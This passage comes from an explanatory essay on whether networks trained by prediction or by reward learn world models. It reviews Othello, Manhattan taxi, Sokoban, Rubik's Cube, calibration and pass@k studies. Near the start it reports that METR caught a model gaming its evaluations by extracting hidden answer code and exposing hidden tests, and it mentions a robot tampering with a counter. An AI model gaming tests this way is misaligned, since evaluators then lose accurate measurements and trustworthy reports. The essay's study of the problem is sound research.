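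The tampering does show that the robot knows something about the counter. Satisfying a grader can require detailed knowledge of the environment, but that knowledge may be about the test rather than the machine the onlooker wanted to learn about. Reward training raises the probability of whatever the grader rewards, including tricks like this one.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, ran into the problem when it tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In other cases, it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with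 the same software.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, for the same model on the same tasks. The interval in the middle row is very wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It adds that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and its post does not link the cheating to any particular stage of training.

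METR's time horizon compares the model with human working time, not with the best achievable chance of success, so it is neither a goal depth nor a regret. But anyone estimating regret from such a test would face the same choice about whether to count cheating as success or failure. The theorems would require counting it as failure, because the stated goal excludes it. This could understate what the model knows, since a model that copies a hidden answer may also have been able to work it out.

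## Experiments in small worlds with known rules

In a game or an artificial environment, unlike in ordinary text, researchers know the rules and can compare them with what a network has learned.

| World | What the network learned from | Kind of training |
|---|---|---|
| Random environment with 20 states | Records of random actions | Prediction of states, followed by planning |
| Othello | Moves from random or championship games | Prediction |
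| Streets of Manhattan | Turns from random or shortest routes | Prediction |
| Sokoban | Its own attempts at puzzles | Reward |
| Rubik's Cube | Random moves and best solutions, then its own attempts | Prediction, then reward |

In all but the first of these worlds, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

### Recovering a model that was there by design

To test their theorem, Richens and colleagues generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on records of random actions, between 500 and 10,000 steps long, with ten agents at each length. No agent learned from reward; each planned with a model fitted to its record, so it contained a world model by construction.

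The procedure for recovering the model used only the agents' bets on runs of successes or failures, much like those in Cifuentes's short goals. The table gives the mean error of the recovered probabilities.

| Maximum goal depth in the questions | Agents with 500 steps of data | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

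At every depth, the agents failed completely on some goals. An agent that had never seen a certain outcome might bet on 300 failures in a row instead of a single success, which is almost certain to lose if the outcome has a probability of 0.05. Even so, the mean error fell roughly as one over the square root of the greatest depth at which an agent kept its mean regret to 0.04 or less. Agents with more data could handle deeper goals, and their choices gave better estimates. Asking the same agent about deeper goals soon stopped improving the estimates, as each column of the table shows.

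The remaining error was probably already in what the agents had learned. In a record of 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average. If an action has five equally likely outcomes, estimating their probabilities by counting gives an average error of about 0.03, close to the 0.031 in the table. The procedure therefore seems to have recovered nearly everything the agents had learned.

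The method worked even though the agents broke the theorem's worst-case assumption, which is encouraging. But the experiment provides little evidence about networks trained by reward, because all of an agent's bets followed from a single set of probabilities. A reward-trained network might instead have learned a separate policy for each kind of goal, and its bets could then contradict one another. Richens and colleagues suggest trying the procedure on existing reinforcement-learning agents that follow goals written in the same logical language, which would be a much more relevant test.

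### Othello from a list of moves

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT to predict the next move from a list of the squares played so far. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. Neither version received the board position or a reward for winning.

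The top prediction of the version trained on random games was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship version. Memorised games can't explain the low error rate, because when Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board in the network's activations using probes, small classifiers trained to read a particular fact from them. At the best layer, the probes misjudged 1.7 per cent of squares in the random-game version and 9.4 per cent in the championship version, compared with about 25 per cent in an untrained network. Li and colleagues then altered the activations until the probe's reading of one disc changed, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves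 on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The method also worked for boards that can never arise in a legal game.

Moves in Othello have fixed effects, so a network whose activations encode the correct board after each move must have computed what that move did. In that sense, it has learned the transition function for moves already in its input. This doesn't show that it computes the effects of a move before the move is played.

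Richens and colleagues have two objections to this kind of evidence. First, researchers train a probe using the correct answers, so some of the knowledge may be in the probe instead of the network. The comparison with an untrained network largely answers this. Second, Richens and colleagues argue that it is circular to rely on a network responding consistently to edits of its activations, because such consistency presupposes a world model. This objection seems less convincing here, since Li and colleagues measured the consistency and the network could have failed.

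Later work strengthened the finding. Li and colleagues had little success with linear probes, the simplest kind, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported a linear representation of the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They found similar board features in all seven, with up to 99 per cent accuracy on a test that did not involve training a probe on correct boards.

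### Does a taxi network know Manhattan?

Predicting legal moves can be a weak test of a world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A network that picks columns at random, regardless of the board position, still makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, because the columns are rarely full.

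Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next turn in taxi rides on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each ride listed the origin, the destination and a series of turns, such as north or south-west. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from "noisy" shortest routes (the shortest after random changes to street lengths), and a third from random walks. All three almost always predicted a legal turn.

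The researchers added two harder tests. The compression test takes two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead, and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test checks whether the network identifies the continuations that are legal in one situation but not in another. The researchers also forced detours on the networks by giving each turn some probability of being replaced with a random legal one.

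| Training routes | Compression score | Distinction recall | Valid rides, no detours | Detour chance 1% | Detour chance 10% | Detour chance 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

Even the random-walk network failed about half of the compression test. The map Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its rides had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To test whether the network had the right map and only made occasional errors, they added random errors to correct rides at the network's error rate. Those rides produced a much better map, and the researchers concluded that the network was far from recovering the real streets.

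Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk network and came to a different conclusion. In one test, they set the activations to represent a particular intersection, gave the network a turn, and checked which intersections the activations then represented most strongly. This comes close to reading the transition function directly. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6 per cent of streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent. Linear probes did better, identifying the next intersection for 89.2 per cent of legal turns at held-out intersections.

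The network also used this map. In 200 cases, Beckmann and colleagues edited the activations to move the taxi's position on the map to a different intersection next to its destination. The network then gave the correct turn for the new position 93 per cent of the time, and never gave that turn without the edit.

The network sometimes lost track of its position. Training rides usually started about nine moves from the destination, but the rides used to draw the map started about 32 moves away. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far off, the network's signal for its current position became weaker. It could then confuse one intersection with another and choose a turn that was legal only at the other. When Beckmann and colleagues restored the correct position after every move, the share of rides that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. Success on a severe detour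 test rose only from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, so losing track of position does not explain all the failures. These errors are also unevenly scattered, which may be why Vafa and colleagues got a better map from evenly scattered errors.

Later results support the case against the shortest-route network. Beckmann and colleagues could read the current intersection from the random-walk network with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections, but from the shortest-route network for only 12.7 per cent. In the shortest-route network, probes for the next intersection were right for 23.5 per cent of turns, and the network never passed the severe detour test. Vafa and colleagues had found that a probe identified the current intersection correctly in 91 per cent of examples from their shortest-route network. That figure counts every example equally, so good results at busy intersections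 could have hidden bad ones elsewhere.

One likely reason is that shortest routes contain no examples of what follows a wrong turn. But the random-walk data also contained about 40 times as many tokens as the shortest-route data, and the network trained on it was larger. The network trained on noisy routes was as large as the random-walk network and had 14 times as many training tokens as the shortest-route network, yet its map was about as poor as the shortest-route network's. It therefore seems likely that the variety of the routes mattered most.

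Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. The model trained on random games passed their tests and kept playing legally after forced moves, while the model trained on championship games failed as soon as they forced a move. The amount of data is harder to rule out as the explanation here, because the championship model was trained on less than a hundredth as many games.

### Planning learned from reward

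In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained by reinforcement learning for 250 million steps on puzzles with four boxes. The network was "model-free", meaning it had no built-in component for predicting how the game would respond. A bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable, so Sokoban doesn't meet Theorem 1's assumption that there is always a way back.

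Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would step onto it again and from which side, and whether it would push a box off it and in which direction. Probes given the network's activations did far better than probes given only the board. When drawn as arrows, the activation-based predictions usually formed paths from boxes to targets. In some puzzles, the network's plan changed from a short route to a longer one after the short route proved impossible.

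The network seemed to build these plans by searching forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before its first move, its plans became more accurate. Early in training, the network began to benefit reliably from extra steps before moving only once the probes could read its plans well.

They also tested whether the plans affected what the agent did. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, and altered the activations to discourage the short route and encourage the first step of the long one. The agent followed the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer they altered. Random alterations of a similar size worked 28 to 34 per cent of the time. Redirecting a box worked 56 to 81 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random alterations.

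This is strong evidence that a network can learn from reward to anticipate the results of its actions, but weaker evidence for a world model as defined here. The probes recovered what the agent was going to do and where the boxes would go as a result, both of which depend on its policy. An agent that never plans to push a box into a corner may not represent what would happen if it did. Bush and colleagues didn't recover the effects of every action and compare them with the rules, so their results support at most a partial world model.

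The network kept a separate set of activations for each square of the board, which may also have helped. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network with a different design and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents learn to plan in general.

### Prediction first, then reward

In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) trained transformers by prediction and then by reward. Each network received the colours of a scrambled 2×2×2 or 3×3×3 Rubik's Cube and had to write a list of moves that solved it.

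Some networks learned only to imitate the shortest solutions. Others first learned to predict the colour of every square after each move in a random sequence, and then to imitate solutions. A third group learned both tasks at the same time. Because each move always has the same effect, predicting the colours trains a network directly on the transition function.

Gupta and colleagues measured the quality of the resulting models with linear probes for the colours. They also edited the activations to represent a different cube and checked whether the network chose a good move for that cube. Networks that had learned to predict the colours did better on both measures.

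In the reward stage, each network attempted each cube eight times and earned 1 for each attempt that solved it and 0 for each that didn't. The table shows the percentage of 3×3×3 cubes that the networks solved within three moves of the minimum. The last two columns give the results of using the second half of the data for more of the same training or for reward training.

| Training on the first half of the data | First half only | Then more of the same | Then reward |
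|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 14.7 | 15.0 | 16.9 |
| Colour prediction, then imitation | 23.5 | 24.2 | 27.9 |
| Both together | 25.7 | 26.8 | 29.6 |

Reward training helped more than extra training of the earlier kind in every row. But it added only 2 to 4 percentage points to the first column, while learning to predict colours added 9 to 11. The networks in the last row practised on the same cubes and solutions as those in the first, so extra practice cubes can't explain their lead. However, they were also given the correct colours after each move.

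In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues kept the imitation and reward stages short and varied only the amount of colour prediction. On the 2×2×2 cube, a network with no colour prediction solved about 0.01 per cent of cubes both before and after reward training. Reward training raised the best network's solve rate from 12.9 to 37.7 per cent. This fits the base model barrier described by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, because a network that almost never solves a cube gets almost no reward.

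The correlation between probe accuracy and the improvement from reward training was 0.80 on the 2×2×2 cube but only 0.35 on the 3×3×3. Without the group of networks with the lowest probe accuracy, the correlations rise to 0.94 and 0.84. Gupta and colleagues explain why these networks behave differently, but leaving out cases that don't fit is bound to strengthen a correlation. On the larger cube, the average improvement ranged only from 4.7 to 6.0 points across groups of networks with very different probe accuracy. Networks with a better model of that cube finished with much higher scores, but mostly because they were already ahead before reward training.

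When a fixed amount of data was divided between imitation and colour prediction, results in the longest runs were best with about an eighth of the data used for colour prediction.

Gupta and colleagues show that a network's world model affects what it gains from reward training, but they do not report how reward training affected the world model. The training might have given the networks a better model of the cube, or it might only have made them better at using the one they had.

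### What the comparison supports

The random-walk taxi network learned most of Manhattan's streets without any reward, so a network can acquire a fairly accurate world model from prediction alone, at least in a world with simple, fixed rules. The Sokoban agent learned to plan without being trained to predict the next state. These results can't be used to rank the two training methods, because the networks and the tests also differed. The taxi network was a transformer that took a list of turns as input, while the Sokoban agent was a different kind of network that took the whole board. Researchers tested the taxi network on the streets and the Sokoban agent on its own future moves.

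The clearest comparisons are within single studies, and most of them test the effect of training data. Networks trained on random Othello games or random Manhattan routes had better world models than those trained on expert games or efficient routes. The cube networks improved when they learned the effects of random moves in addition to which moves were best.

Reward training also changes the data, since a network's own attempts can include positions missing from a record of expert play. But as a Sokoban agent improves, it makes fewer mistakes, and its attempts may cover almost as narrow a range of positions as an expert's.

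Researchers could test this by rewarding the shortest-route taxi network for reaching its destination despite detours, and measuring its knowledge of the streets before and after this training. They would also need to train a second copy of the network only to predict the turns in the same rides. If both copies learned the streets equally well, the improvement would have come from the new data and not from the reward.

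## Language models measured before and after post-training

Developers have released some language models both as a base model and after post-training, so researchers can give both versions the same test. Researchers have compared how well the two predict text, how closely their confidence matches their accuracy, and how many problems they can solve in repeated attempts.

### Predicting text that other people wrote

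Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), a different group from the Othello researchers, compared two base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with RLHF versions of each in *Predicting vs. Acting*. They measured perplexity on nine collections of text. Three contained the kind of text base models learn from, namely Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers. Two contained news stories and papers published after the models came out, one contained instructions with answers, and three contained conversations with chat assistants. The RLHF models had higher perplexity than their base models, even on the assistant conversations, which most resemble what developers train them to write.

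The paper calls this a loss of "world modeling", which here means predicting what comes next in arbitrary documents. A world model in this sense is a distribution over text rather than a transition function.

Some rise in perplexity follows from the mathematics of reward training. In the earlier example using Korbak and colleagues' formula, training raised the probability of the rarer of two answers from 0.1 to 0.45. If people keep writing the two answers in the old proportions, the model's perplexity on their choice rises from 1.38 to 1.86. The ideal policy has lost no information, though, because anyone who knows the rewards and the penalty's weight β can recover the old probabilities by undoing the reweighting.

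A real network might not preserve the old probabilities so neatly. Li and colleagues therefore trained base and RLHF models further on text from each collection to see whether the RLHF models would catch up. The RLHF models remained worse, including on the chat data. The researchers conclude only that recovering the lost accuracy is not trivial. An RLHF model starts with lower accuracy, so the same amount of extra training could leave it behind even if a longer run would close the gap.

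They also tested whether the models still ranked words correctly. Each model had to guess the last word of a story passage, and its score was the number of wrong words it ranked above the right one.

| Llama 2 model | Passages with the right final word | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, base | 68.4% | 7.6 |
| 7 billion parameters, RLHF | 56.7% | 10.0 |
| 70 billion parameters, base | 67.6% | 6.2 |
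| 70 billion parameters, RLHF | 66.5% | 8.6 |

Overconfidence alone can't explain the extra wrong guesses, because the ranking depends only on the order of the probabilities. But reweighting can also change the order. At β = 0.25, the rare answer in the example becomes the more likely one. So this test doesn't show whether the RLHF models had lost knowledge or had only changed in what they were likely to write.

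### Does an agent have to be predictable to itself?

The RLHF models were much better than the base models at predicting their own text. They gave their top choice of token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. On text written by people, the RLHF models spread their probability slightly more widely than the base models did.

Li and colleagues drew 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. They adjusted the sampling so that the base and RLHF models used a similar variety of short phrases, but the RLHF answers still shared far more long passages. On average, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in 60 per cent of the RLHF answers to a prompt. When asked to compare two programming languages, for example, the RLHF model produced the same few passages in the same order in nearly every answer, with varying text in between. The researchers call these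 passages "anchor spans" and suggest that they act as an outline.

They argue that a network with fixed capacity probably cannot avoid some trade-off between predicting text and carrying out plans. To carry out a plan, an agent has to rely on what it will do later, and planning over every continuation it might randomly produce is exponentially harder than planning over a few. But a text predictor has to preserve the real uncertainty about what people will write.

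Douglas and colleagues' card game supports the first half of this argument, because opening with a diamond helps only if the player can rely on its later choices.

The second half is less convincing. The card player needs to be certain only about its own cards, and it can know the rules of the game and still play diamonds every time. A network could in principle be predictable when it acts and uncertain when it reads other people's text. The RLHF models did this to some extent, since they were not overconfident in every case. Their higher perplexity shows that they did it imperfectly, but not that a better training method would fail in the same way.

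Li and colleagues tested models that are now old, none of them trained on verifiable rewards or multi-step tasks, so their results may not carry over to reasoning models or agents. They asked for later work to cover other models and training methods. Some developers of reasoning models leave out the KL term, which lets the network drift further. But training focused on mathematics and code might disturb its predictions of ordinary prose less than RLHF does.

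### Calibration over the meanings of answers

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence should be correct. When a model answers in its own words, researchers have to define its confidence, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer but different strings with separate probabilities. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sample 50 answers to each question and group them by meaning. They take the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence and mark that group's answer right or wrong.

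Nobody trains a base model to be calibrated in this sense, but Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to be, because a miscalibrated model could easily lower its prediction loss. If a model is right only 60 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident, moving 10 percentage points of probability from the favoured meaning to the others would reduce its loss by about 0.023 nats per question. Training to minimise the loss should find such a simple improvement. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule that adjusts the favoured meaning's probability according to the model's confidence in it would lower the loss.

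Calibration requires much less of a model than a low excess loss does, because a model that knows little can still be calibrated if it spreads its probability across enough possible answers.

A language model writes one token at a time. To make every wording of the answer "Paris" slightly less likely, it has to adjust its probabilities for the first token, so before writing anything it needs a rough estimate of how likely it is to answer "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect calibration only when a model can predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone. They prove some steps of this argument and conjecture the rest.

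They tested it in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions.

| Model and style of answer | What the theory predicts | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, a word or a sentence | Calibrated | Nearly all well calibrated, even below a billion parameters |
| Base model, step by step | No guarantee | Underconfident on mathematics |
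| Instruction-tuned model, any style | No guarantee | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |

When a base model worked through grade-school problems step by step, its most common answer was almost always right, but many of its attempts ended in other answers, so its confidence was too low. This underconfidence arose without any change to the model's weights. Someone comparing a base model's short answers with a reasoning model's long ones could therefore mistake an effect of answering style for one of training.

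A comparison within one family of models suggests that direct preference optimisation worsens calibration. The researchers tested the base model Mistral 7B, a version fine-tuned on demonstrations, and a version that was also trained with direct preference optimisation. The last was badly miscalibrated, while the other two were better. Fine-tuning on demonstrations uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, so the theory can cover it, but preference optimisation uses a different kind. The comparison did not include reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards.

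A reward for correct answers could cause overconfidence. Suppose a base model can't distinguish between questions of a certain type, each with two plausible answers. The first answer is right for 70 per cent of the questions, and the model gives it 70 per cent of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, and its chance of being right on a single attempt is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 per cent. It would be right 70 per cent of the time if it always gave the first answer, so reward training pushes it towards doing that. Its confidence, measured by sampling, then rises to 100 per cent, although it still can't tell the questions apart.

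### Rewards for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that a model would gain from stating its confidence accurately. The model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. It gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared distance between q and that result. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward works out to

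p² − (q − p)².

The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability, p, that it is right. With the usual reward, the expected value is p, so the model gains nothing from making its stated probability, q, accurate.

Some penalties for false confidence would not work. If the researchers had used a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. A model could earn 0 instead by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

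The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on questions that each require two paragraphs of evidence. In two thirds of the examples, they removed one or both paragraphs, so the model often couldn't be sure of the answer. They also tested it on six other sets of questions. Calibration error in this table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
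|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model that always reports 100 per cent confidence has a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers. The model trained for correctness got 37 per cent of the trained task and 46 per cent of the other tasks wrong. These error rates almost exactly match its calibration errors, so it seems to have reported near certainty for almost every answer. Its calibration error on the trained task was lower than the base model's because it was right more often, not because it judged its answers better.

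The base model's error of 0.53 is compatible with the good calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found, because the two groups measured different things. Damani and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence as a number after reasoning, while Nakkiran and colleagues counted how often it gave the same answer. A base model may vary its answers appropriately and still write "95 per cent" because that is what a confident author would write.

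The correctness-trained model had also kept some information about which answers were right that its stated confidence did not reveal. On the trained task, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher token probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 72 per cent of the time. For stated confidence, the figure was 50 per cent, no better than chance. The token probabilities were far too high overall, however, and on mathematics they separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance.

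Asking the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a number reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without such reasoning, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, worked with sampled answers instead of stated numbers. The usual reward gives every wrong attempt the same zero, so a model gets no extra penalty for repeating one wrong answer, and the repetition looks like confidence. They added a reward that favours right attempts that agree with the model's other attempts and wrong attempts that disagree with them. For a Qwen model, the average calibration error over four sets of questions was 0.26 both before and after training for correctness alone, but 0.11 with the added reward. For a Llama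 model, it was 0.17 before training, 0.19 after training for correctness alone and 0.11 with the added reward.

Yu and colleagues started from at least one model that was no longer a base model, a Llama model that had already been instruction-tuned. On the trained task, this model was right 27 per cent of the time after training with their reward, compared with 31 per cent after training for correctness alone.

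In both studies, calibration improved when the researchers kept reinforcement learning but changed the reward. This suggests that the damage to calibration comes from a reward that ignores confidence, not from reinforcement learning itself. But a calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large, so the right reward does not guarantee good calibration outside the training tasks.

Outsiders can't easily check how today's leading models compare. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) looked at reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OLMo 3, and found calibration results in none of them. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 described how RLHF affected that model's calibration.

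### One success in many attempts

Researchers who ask whether reward training gives a model new abilities often measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its pass@k for that problem is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Researchers then average over problems. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a pass@100 of 63 per cent.

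The model that chooses between two plausible answers is an example of why the result can depend on k. It gives the first answer 70 per cent of the time before reward training and every time afterwards.

| Attempts per question | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 70% |
| 2 | 79% | 70% |
| 10 | 99% | 70% |

Reward training improves a language model's first attempt at a question, but further attempts no longer help. The model from before this training scores higher when each is allowed ten attempts because its attempts include both answers, not because it contains more knowledge about the questions.

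*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, is a much-cited paper on this dispute. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu list it among several works that found reward training mostly sharpens the base model's distribution and does not produce answers outside the base model's range. They also cite opposing work, which argues that rewards for final answers can genuinely improve on the base model.

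Sharpening a distribution makes likely texts more likely and unlikely ones less so, for example by squaring every probability and rescaling. Two answers with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 would then have 0.84 and 0.16. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu point to evidence that sampling from a sharpened base model can match or beat reinforcement learning. Sharpening uses no reward, so in those cases the base model must already have favoured good answers.

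Experiments with random rewards suggest the same thing. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extensive preparation in mathematics, using random numbers as rewards. Its mathematics scores rose, reproducing an earlier finding. OLMo 3, which lacked this preparation, did not improve. The researchers' explanation is that a model samples its likely answers more often, so those answers receive more of the random rewards. On a narrow set of mathematics prompts, this can reinforce answers that were already right. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so a higher score after training doesn't by itself show that a model has learned any mathematics.

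The main evidence for new abilities comes from more informative rewards. Clay and colleagues used a competition problem that asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, with one pair in common, so the answer is 117. They designed a dense reward that gives partial credit for any of five parts of the solution. They conclude, as with the film quotation, that dense rewards can succeed where a reward for the final answer alone fails.

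This limits the claim that reward training can only sharpen abilities the model already has. But a reward that recognises five parts of the solution to one problem supplies much of that solution. A model that learns from it gains an ability without necessarily discovering anything on its own, and it might not be able to solve a different equation.

Part of the dispute is about what "new" means. A base model assigns some probability to almost any text, so it could nearly always have produced a given answer. Researchers can only say that it didn't do so in the attempts they made. If 256 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent.

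Long tasks make it even harder to distinguish a new ability from a more reliable existing one. Suppose a task has twenty steps, all of which must succeed, and a base model gets each step right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts, so no ordinary test would record a success. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95 per cent, the model completes the task 36 per cent of the time. This looks like a new ability when only the whole task is scored, but the model has become more reliable at steps it could already do.

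### Knowledge that a model's usual attempts conceal

A single success can be strong evidence that a base model has learned something. In the earlier example of a 20-token answer with ten possible tokens at each position, a base model that finds the answer once in a hundred attempts must already assign the right tokens high probability. Specifying the sequence takes about 66 bits, and the model's probabilities supply about 60 of them. A program that recognises the right sequence needs to supply only the other 7 or so, by picking the one success out of a hundred attempts.

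The model's ordinary policy does not reveal what it knows about the task, because the policy also gives probability to the many other things that authors of such texts might do. Someone who watched the model fail in only a few attempts might conclude that it knew nothing.

The inference is much weaker for short answers. In the competition that Clay and colleagues used, answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 23 per cent chance of finding the answer to a given problem within 256 attempts. To tell knowledge from luck, researchers need to compare a model's success rate with that of random guessing, or check the reasoning that led to the answer.

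The theorems also assume low regret in a single attempt, which repeated attempts can't replace. If a perfect agent always succeeds at a task and a base model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the model's regret is 0.99. A system that lets the model try a hundred times and keeps any success has a regret of 0.37, but it needs a reliable way to check for success and a task that it can restart.

On the diagnostic goals, counting a success in any of several attempts would hide what an onlooker wants to learn, because even a robot that picks its lamp by tossing a coin has a 99.9 per cent chance of winning its bet at least once in ten attempts.

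### Predicting results and predicting text

Nakkiran and colleagues derive calibration for questions like those in the training text, where the loss rewards matching the answers people wrote. They would not necessarily expect it on questions about common misconceptions, where many people write the wrong answer. Similarly, the predictor that learned from the stock trader's log was calibrated on her trades but wrong about the trades it made itself.

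Perplexity combines errors about results with errors about everything else in a text. Suppose a robot presses reset at every stall, and its log uses 20 tokens for each press, one of which records whether the machine restarted. A base model trained on the technicians' log gives a restart a probability of 0.95, but the true probability for this robot is 0.70. Post-training corrects this probability but makes the model worse at predicting the wording, by 0.1 nats on each of the other 19 tokens.

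The loss on the result falls by 0.32 nats, while the loss on the wording rises by 1.9. Perplexity on the log goes up by about 8 per cent, even though the model's estimate of the transition probability is now exact. Perplexity could also fall while a model got worse at predicting restarts, if it got better at predicting the wording. To find out what post-training did to a world model, researchers would have to score the result tokens separately and use logs in which the choice of action did not depend on facts hidden from the model.

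## Language agents trained in interactive environments

When a language model works at a computer terminal, the log contains both the commands it wrote and the terminal's replies. Researchers can therefore score its predictions of the replies separately. Two groups did this in 2026, comparing agents trained only by task reward with agents that also learned to predict the replies.

### One round of training

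In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) trained agents to complete command-line tasks such as processing data. The model gets a written task. On each turn, it writes some reasoning and a command, and a program runs the command and adds the output to the model's context. After up to 16 turns, automatic tests give a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

The model makes 16 attempts at each task, and each attempt gets a score, called its advantage:

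(reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If two of 16 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.125. The passing attempts get an advantage of about 2.6 and the failing ones about −0.4. Training then makes every token the model wrote in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely, with a limit on how far any probability can move at once. It reinforces a useless command in a passing attempt as strongly as the command that solved the task. If all 16 attempts fail, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from them. For a model with a 5 per cent chance of success, that happens in 44 per cent of groups.

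The terminal's output stays in the context, but Shrivastava and colleagues state that it gets "no direct training signal". Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, also write the usual objective as a sum over the agent's actions. Reward training can change how the network processes the environment's replies, since its next action depends on them, but any improvement in predicting those replies has to be a by-product.

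### Prediction before and after reward training

Lu and colleagues tested for this by-product in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by reward alone and another with their method, PaW, which adds a loss for predicting ALFWorld's replies. They then tested both copies' predictions on 256 unseen cases, measuring perplexity on the actual reply and accuracy on a multiple-choice question with eight options. The wrong options were the real results of other actions taken from the same state, so familiarity with ALFWorld's wording helps little and the model has to match the action to its result.

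| Measure in ALFWorld | Before | After reward only | After reward and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 4.1% | 70.0% | 77.9% |
| Perplexity on the next reply | 1.81 | 1.98 | 1.38 |
| Right result chosen from eight | 28% | 22% | 42% |

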